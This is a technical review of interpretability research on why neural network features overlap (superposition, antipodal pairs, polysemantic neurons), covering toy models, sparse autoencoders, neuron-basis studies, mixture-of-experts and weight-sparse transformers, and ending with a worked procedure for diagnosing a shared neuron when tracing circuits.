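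The match is close, but it reveals little about why features overlap inside these models. More than fifty thousand tokens can't all have orthogonal directions in a few thousand dimensions, so the output layer necessarily has too few dimensions. The fit also can't separate the effect of width from that of depth, because wider models usually have more layers. An exponent near 1 could also arise without superposition. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many units perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out as 1/m, although that model mainly describes networks with more capacity than they need.

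The overlaps themselves would shrink with width in much the same way under different explanations:

| Source of overlap | Average squared dot product | Individual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage, with directions spread as evenly as possible | (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) | All overlap slightly |
| Random directions | 1/m | Most overlap slightly, by varying amounts |
| Collisions at initialisation | 1/(2m) | A few are exact opposites, and the rest are orthogonal |

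The last row follows from the earlier estimate that two features form an incidental pair with probability 1/(2m). All three averages roughly halve when the width doubles, as long as n is much larger than m. To tell the causes apart, a researcher therefore has to look at the whole distribution of overlaps and check whether the same pairs overlap with a new random seed.

The toy experiments also show why the results of retraining without weight decay can be hard to interpret. Weight decay can merge correlated features, so removing it may reduce overlap. But in Liu and colleagues' model, which had independent features and too few dimensions, weight decay made the network drop features, so removing it increased overlap. Both effects could occur at once in a real network.

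### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a measure for layers inside a network. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each learned direction is active over many inputs. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

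Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to avoid interference, and they define superposition as F exceeding the layer's width. In 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, F had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' weights.

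Elhage and colleagues suggested that adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause wrong answers, should reduce superposition, since attackers can exploit interference. In later tests on image classifiers, the effect depended on how much capacity the network had for its task. With two classes, the number of effective features rose, at most doubling. With ten, it often fell, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the number of features in the later layers increased up to fourfold, but this increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

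So networks with spare dimensions may use them to represent more features. F cannot show whether those features overlap, because it does not depend on the angles between their directions. For example, if a layer with 20 dimensions has 12 equally active features, F is 12 whether the features are all orthogonal or form six antipodal pairs that leave 14 dimensions unused. Both cases count as no superposition, so the measure cannot detect overlap in a layer with spare dimensions. F can also underestimate how many dimensions features need. The four directions with unequal shares above have an F of 2.6 but need four dimensions to be orthogonal.

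Another of the paper's experiments supports the toy model's account of sparsity. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal networks had about 12 effective features. When the compressed layer had fewer dimensions than that, the features did not go into superposition, and performance collapsed. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, and the toy model also avoids sharing dimensions between such dense features.

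The measure has several weaknesses because it relies on sparse autoencoders. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept rising as the autoencoder grew, because it split single features into several. A stronger penalty made the count level off, but too strong a penalty suppressed real features. Learned directions that play no part in the network's computation inflate the count, and poor reconstruction can lower it. For one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, the paper gives an effective count of 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings. Even then, the counts could differ because the autoencoder works better on one network than on the other.

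### Evidence that neurons mix less than expected

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenged the evidence that had persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Its author, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found no later neuron that does so.

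Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. This is evidence against a simple shortage of neurons, because the number of parameters did not increase. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, a neuron might respond to cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. A shortage therefore led the network to merge related features, much as the toy model merges correlated ones, rather than pair unrelated ones.

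Cammarata studied neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs seem to grow out of a single job during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

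Counting poles separately could also hide antipodal pairs. If a neuron activates positively for French and negatively for dogs, each pole represents one feature, but the two features still share a dimension. The toy model often produces this arrangement, and the 90% estimate can't rule it out.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed up with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

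Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. The work was part of a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect each time.

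A neuron that computed two unrelated outputs, like the shared neurons in the absolute-value network, would write to both outputs whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They translated the neurons' vectors into words with a linear map called the J-lens, so they may have missed concepts that no single word expresses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients distort this map, and their improved version filters out spurious words.

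### Replies and the standard view

The same news report quotes two researchers who were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of leading models' internals that researchers understand at below 0.01%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model that Tigges and colleagues had tested, the share rose from about 8% to 18% after inneratom-ai included a group of neurons that is always active, which the original test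 had left untouched. These results suggest that explaining a single prediction gets harder as models grow. They don't show whether each neuron has one job, because even a rarely active neuron can respond to several unrelated features.

The standard view may still hold for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. The residual stream has much more to compress, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that splitting a model's weights into components with one method yielded fewer active components than neurons.

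This would reconcile the neuron findings with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured directions in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons but writes to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap even if every neuron represents a single feature. A finding of superposition in one part of a model is therefore weak evidence about another part.

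### Changing the architecture

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to separate the causes, because features in different experts cannot interfere within a layer. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, divided the toy autoencoder into experts, each with its own weights, and added a router. They compared an ordinary model with 100 features and 20 dimensions with mixtures that had the same total number of dimensions. A mixture of four experts with five dimensions each represented fewer features per dimension than the ordinary model, but had a higher loss. Overlap therefore depends on how a network organises its dimensions as well as on how many it has.

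Chaudhari and colleagues report that superposition fell further with 10 and 20 experts, but their printed formula may exaggerate this trend. The formula averages over the experts using the router's weights, then divides by the number of experts active at once. If those weights add up to 1, as the paper's description implies, the division is unnecessary, and a mixture with five active experts and one feature per dimension would score 0.2 instead of 1. The comparison with four experts is unaffected because only one is active at a time.

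A smaller experiment comes closer to the case of spare dimensions. Its models had three features and four dimensions, split evenly between two experts. When each feature was active in roughly 30% to 50% of inputs, some of the trained models still stored features in superposition, probably because the router sent each input to only one expert. If all three features were active, the network had to reconstruct them from that expert's two dimensions. Researchers studying such a model should therefore count the dimensions available for each input, not just the total.

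Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed unusually selective when measured only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

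### Measuring the share of each cause

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the overlap in a real vision or language model comes from each cause. Liu and colleagues measured overlap where there were certainly too few dimensions. Bereska and colleagues' count doesn't include the angles between feature directions, and the neuron studies looked at what neurons do without measuring those angles.

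A researcher could measure the shares by planting known features in the training data. These could be a few dozen artificial properties, such as invented words that change what comes next. The researcher would choose how often each property occurs and which occur together, and so would know these features exactly, even though the model's other features remained unknown. Regressing the activations on the planted labels would give the planted features' directions, and summing the squared dot products between those directions would give their total overlap.

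The next step would be to retrain the model with different combinations of the possible causes changed and record how much overlap disappears. Changing only one cause at a time isn't enough, because the separate effects can't simply be added. In the earlier linear example, overlap required both correlation and weight decay, so removing either one eliminates all of it, and each would seem to cause 100% of the overlap. Four changes (greater width, longer training, no weight decay and no correlations) make 16 combinations including the original, or 80 training runs with five random seeds each. Averaging each change's effect over every order in which the four could be made gives shares that add up to the total reduction. Comparing seeds would show how much of the remaining overlap involves different pairs of features each time, as expected if it comes from collisions at initialisation.

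Even random directions overlap less in a wider space, so a researcher who widens the layer should compare the drop in overlap with the drop expected for random directions. The shares would apply only to the planted features, so the researcher should give those features frequencies and correlations similar to those of natural features. The researcher should also repeat the measurement on a few natural features that are easy to label, such as the language of a text. The residual stream and the neurons need separate measurements, because one can be short of dimensions when the other is not.

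## Finding circuits without inferring them from width

A researcher who relies on the capacity intuition can trace a wrong circuit by making either of two mistakes. One is to assume that a layer with spare dimensions gives each feature its own neuron. The other is to take polysemantic neurons as proof that the layer is too small.

### A wide layer with a shared neuron

Suppose a toy autoencoder has 32 neurons and 20 features, each of which is 1 in 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Training includes an L1 penalty on the activations. Eighteen features each get their own neuron. The other two, "the text is French" and "the text mentions a dog", share neuron 7 as an antipodal pair, with weights of about 1 and −1. The remaining 13 neurons are idle.

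A researcher who expects one feature per neuron looks at the inputs that activate neuron 7 most, finds French texts, and labels it the French neuron. Neuron 7 has a weight of 1 to the French output and −1 to the dog output, so the French feature seems to raise the French output and suppress the dog output. No neuron responds most strongly to dog texts, so the network also seems to lack a dog feature.

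Both conclusions are wrong. Dogs make neuron 7 negative, and the weight of −1 turns that into a positive dog output. French texts make the dog output negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, as in any antipodal pair. If the researcher disables neuron 7 to test the French circuit, the network also stops recognising dogs, which makes that ability appear to depend on French.

A single feature can also depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

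A network designed to have no superposition can still have neurons that respond to several features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to prevent superposition by making activations sparse. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons didn't each represent a single feature.

To explain this, they consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. Each input contains exactly one feature, and each feature predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three words. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.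 With squared error on the predicted probabilities, both options have a loss of 1/2.

This example has fewer neurons than features, so it doesn't show that features would still share a neuron if there were one for each. But A and B have the same effect on the neuron, so no decoder can distinguish them, and the neuron is polysemantic without superposition. So even after ruling out superposition, we can't assume that each neuron represents only one feature.

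### Mixed neurons in a layer that is large enough

Now suppose a different layer, also with 32 neurons, multiplies two inputs, x and y. It uses the two neurons described earlier, (x + y)² and (x − y)², and outputs a quarter of their difference. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6.

Both neurons respond to both inputs. A researcher who concludes that the layer has too few neurons might take them for x neurons and delete the weights from y as interference. The output then becomes (9 − 9)/4 = 0, and it is zero for all other values of x and y too, because the computation needs those weights. The two input directions are orthogonal, so measuring their overlap would have prevented the mistake.

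Assuming that a network is short of dimensions also affects which tools researchers use. Cammarata argues that researchers wrongly attributed the mixed neurons in InceptionV1 to such a shortage, and so began training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the first. The second model may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through those neurons.

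### How shared directions create false connections

The apparent connection from French to the dog output is an interference weight. Olah and colleagues study such connections by treating the toy model as a circuit that links every input feature to every output feature, with strengths given by the entries of WᵀW. Ideally, WᵀW would be the identity, so any non-zero entry off the diagonal is interference.

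Their main example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Of the 10,000 possible connections, 100 are real and the other 9,900 should be zero, but 20 dimensions are too few to make them all zero. If the model represents every feature with a direction of length 1, the lower bound on squared dot products given earlier implies that the false connections have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20.

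Olah and colleagues trained a second model with a different random seed and compared each connection across the two models. The real connections were clearly positive in both, while the strength of a false connection in one model did not predict its strength in the other. Both models had stopped training early. In fully trained models, the real connections matched perfectly, and the false ones formed a more regular pattern but still differed between models.

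The comparison is less reliable when a network does more than copy. In a second experiment, the model had to reproduce a random set of connections of varying strength among 128 features, using 16 dimensions. Some false connections were then as large as real ones, as also happens in language models. Olah and colleagues had difficulty finding settings in which the comparison remained useful. In some settings, both seeds led to the same arrangement, so the false connections agreed too. The settings they chose avoided this problem only until training converged.

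Researchers can also train the connections between features directly, without the narrow layer, and count any difference from the observed connections as interference. Or they can delete each connection in turn and measure how the loss changes. Both methods must handle n² connections for n features, which is 100 trillion for a model with ten million learned features.

The loss test can be worked out by hand for the French and dog pair. If the two features are independent and each is present with probability p = 0.01, the French output, which has a connection of 1 from French and −1 from dog, is wrong only when both are present. This adds p² = 0.0001 to the loss. Deleting the connection from dog removes this error. Deleting the connection from French instead makes the output zero on every input, which raises the loss by p − p² = 0.0099. The two connections are equally strong, so sorting by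 strength could not distinguish them, but deleting the one from French raises the loss about 100 times as much as deleting the one from dog lowers it.

Olah and colleagues also tested four measures that take less compute than the loss test: a connection's strength, its average contribution to the target feature, the same average weighted toward inputs on which the target is strongly active, and how often the connection has any effect. They compared the results with those of the loss test. Missing a minor connection does little harm, so counting the real connections a measure found was less informative than adding up how much those connections reduced the loss. The four measures looked more promising by this total than by the count.

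They also warn that if a researcher expands a model to give every feature its own dimension and then trains more than one of its weight matrices, gradient descent may change the features themselves and introduce new superposition. They do not test this, but it is another reason not to expect a network's features to stay the same when it is widened.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies these ideas to the model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. Writing out all its connections between word pieces, positions, learned features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. One feature was active on line breaks in computer code. The weights that mattered most to it were negative ones from spaces and similar characters, which kept it off except at line breaks. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path,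 through attention, almost exactly cancelled the changes with position.

Ranking the weights by how much they changed the model's predictions exposed many false connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, roughly half the weights slightly reduced the loss on average. Removing every harmful weight would therefore still leave tens of millions of useful ones, far too many for a readable circuit.

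### Directions that steer a feature but do not detect it

Antipodal pairs also cause problems for researchers who trace circuits through sparse autoencoders. Bal's toy model had 32 features of declining importance and eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of the features. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 latents each on the model's activations. A latent is a unit that adds one learned direction to the reconstruction when it is active. Bal then paired each of the 22 features with the latent whose direction was most nearly parallel to the feature's own, ignoring the sign. By a common standard, a cosine of at least 0.90 means the autoencoder has recovered the feature.

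Bal used two interventions to test whether each matched latent affected its feature's output. In the ablation test, Bal presented one feature alone, switched off its latent, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. In the steering test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent and measured how much the feature's output rose.

In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but two of the matched latents, both with cosines above 0.999, never fired in 500 samples that contained their feature. In a degraded autoencoder, which allowed 13 active latents at a time instead of four, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as features that had passed the test, but only one of them had.

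Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness. In the well-trained autoencoder, 22 features passed and two of their matching latents never fired (9%), as before. In the degraded one, 18 features passed and three of their latents never fired (17%). Both failure rates are far below the 77% in the abstract.

All the silent matches in the repeat came from antipodal pairs. For example, features 1 and 8 had the same latent as their best match because their directions were almost exactly opposite. The encoder lets only positive values through, so the latent fired for every sample of feature 1 and for none of feature 8. Bal could still steer feature 8 by forcing the latent to a negative value, which raised the feature's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

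The results suggest that better training can sometimes remove this problem, although Bal argues that it can't. The degraded autoencoder had silent matches in three pairs, while the well-trained one had them in only two of those, so the well-trained one must have had a working latent for each side of the third pair.

The shared neuron in the wide layer could mislead a researcher in the same way. If an autoencoder learned a latent for French but not for dogs, that latent would match the dog direction perfectly except for its sign. It would be inactive on non-French text that mentioned a dog, so the researcher might conclude that information about dogs does not pass through the layer. Extra width does not prevent this, because the pairs that form by chance in wide layers are antipodal. The researcher can detect the problem before any intervention by checking whether one latent is the best match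 for two features, with opposite signs.

Bal also ran the tests on a published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the latents for those seven never fired. That is too few to estimate a rate for real models.

### Training with few connections

Another option is to train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers that predict Python code. After each training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it hard to spread a feature over many neurons.

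For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, had only nine connections. One of its neurons detects an opening mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies that second neuron's value to the end of the string.

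Even this clean circuit uses both signs of one neuron, as the neuron for French and dogs does. This causes no errors here because a string can't open with both kinds of mark. A researcher could describe the arrangement as two features in an antipodal pair or as one feature, the type of mark.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than its small size.

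Their results also separate the effect of width from that of the number of connections. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same lowered the loss and produced smaller circuits. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that splitting neurons without adding weights reduced mixing.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. On harder tasks, some neurons still served several functions.

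*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on three tasks with English text, although the advantage was small and inconsistent on one. But the search for small circuits could also find ones the original model did not use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar units) did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

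Some neurons also changed their role once the rest of the network was switched off. In one circuit, a neuron detected questions, but in the complete model its activity did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

Another task was to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The prompts used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked equally well. Drori repeated the search with 100 random seeds, and 77 of the resulting circuits performed well enough to analyse. On new prompts with two names of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, whereas the complete model gave it 0.81 on average.

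Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training. The search set disabled neurons to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average activations but may have made the circuits less faithful. One commenter pointed out that a search can choose deletions whose errors cancel out, and recommended switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the remaining network instead.

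In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by testing single weights. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule also worked on new text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
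|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same architecture and stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, and they suggest that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand. Part of the gap may be because a single weight matters less in a dense network, which makes its effect harder to describe. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable short rule.

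The extra computation may be manageable for a small network, but retraining with sparse weights produces a new network that may not use the same circuits as the original. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with maps between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

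### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a researcher wants to trace the circuit for French in the network with 20 features and 32 neurons, and knows only that neuron 7 responds to both French and dogs. The two checks that need no training come first. The last check tests the circuit itself, which is easier to interpret once the researcher knows what causes the overlap.

| Check | Result | What it implies |
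|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure dot products, lengths and rank | The two directions are orthogonal | The neuron is mixed, but the features don't overlap |
| 2. Count the functions the layer must compute | Separate circuits need more than 32 neurons | A shortage is possible, so widen the layer and retrain |
| 3. Continue training on new, denser inputs | The overlap shrinks | Training was unfinished or the training set too small |
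| 4. Retrain with ten new seeds | The same pair overlaps in three or more runs | Correlated features or a shared computation are likely |
| 5. Reverse one starting weight and retrain | The pair no longer forms | The starting weights caused the overlap |
| 6. Move one feature to an idle neuron | Outputs change as the circuit predicts | The connection between the two features was interference |

In the first check, the directions for French and dog both have a length of about 1, and their dot product is about −1. Each has a feature dimensionality of 1/2, while the other 18 features each have a dimensionality of 1. The 20 directions occupy 19 dimensions, so the network has put two features in one dimension despite having room to separate them. If the dot product had been 0, the researcher could have read each feature along its own direction and skipped the search for a cause.

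Copying 20 features takes 20 dimensions, so the layer has 12 to spare. If it had to compute absolute values with two ReLU neurons per feature, it would need 40 neurons and be eight short. The count should leave out functions that can be read from the layer but that the network doesn't use.

French and dog occur together in only one input in 10,000, so the third check raises the probability of each feature to 10%, which makes them occur together in one input in 100. The researcher also adds a little noise to the weights to move the pair off its critical point, and trains for long enough to separate an obtuse overlap. If the dot product returns to −1 every time, unfinished training is an unlikely cause, and the L1 penalty may be keeping the dot product there.

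By chance, any particular pair of features should share a neuron in about one run in 64. The probability that the same pair would do so by chance in three or more of ten new runs is less than 1 in 2,000. If French and dog did, the researcher would retrain without weight decay and then with the correlation between the features removed. If other pairs share neurons in the new runs but French and dog never do again, the result fits a chance collision.

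The fifth check can confirm this if the initial weights are available and both features are strongest on neuron 7 in them, with opposite signs. If reversing the sign of dog's weight moves dog to another neuron, the initial weights caused the overlap. Without the initial weights, the researcher can say only that the evidence is consistent with chance.

The sixth check returns to the original trained network. If neuron 7 works as the researcher thinks, a French text that mentions a dog should make its two inputs cancel, so the network outputs neither feature. A test set of 1,000 ordinary inputs would probably contain no such text, so the researcher has to construct one. The researcher then moves dog's weight from neuron 7 to an idle neuron. This should correct the outputs for texts with both features without changing those for texts with only one. The reconstruction loss should fall by 2p²,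 or 0.0002. Disabling neuron 7 should then remove only the French output.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. The weakest claim is that a feature is present in the activations, and the strongest explains the network's computation. The stronger claims need an intervention. The first check supports the claim that a decoder can read French from neuron 7 when no dog is present. If the sixth check succeeds, the researcher can also claim that French reaches its output through neuron 7, and can leave the neuron's connection to the dog output out of the circuit. The fifth check supports a claim about why the two features share a neuron in this run.

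With another seed, French might have a neuron to itself or share one with a different feature, so these results do not justify calling neuron 7 a French neuron or claiming that features have to share neurons in a network of this size. To find out whether two trained networks use the same circuit, a researcher should therefore compare the connections between their features rather than the neurons that carry them.
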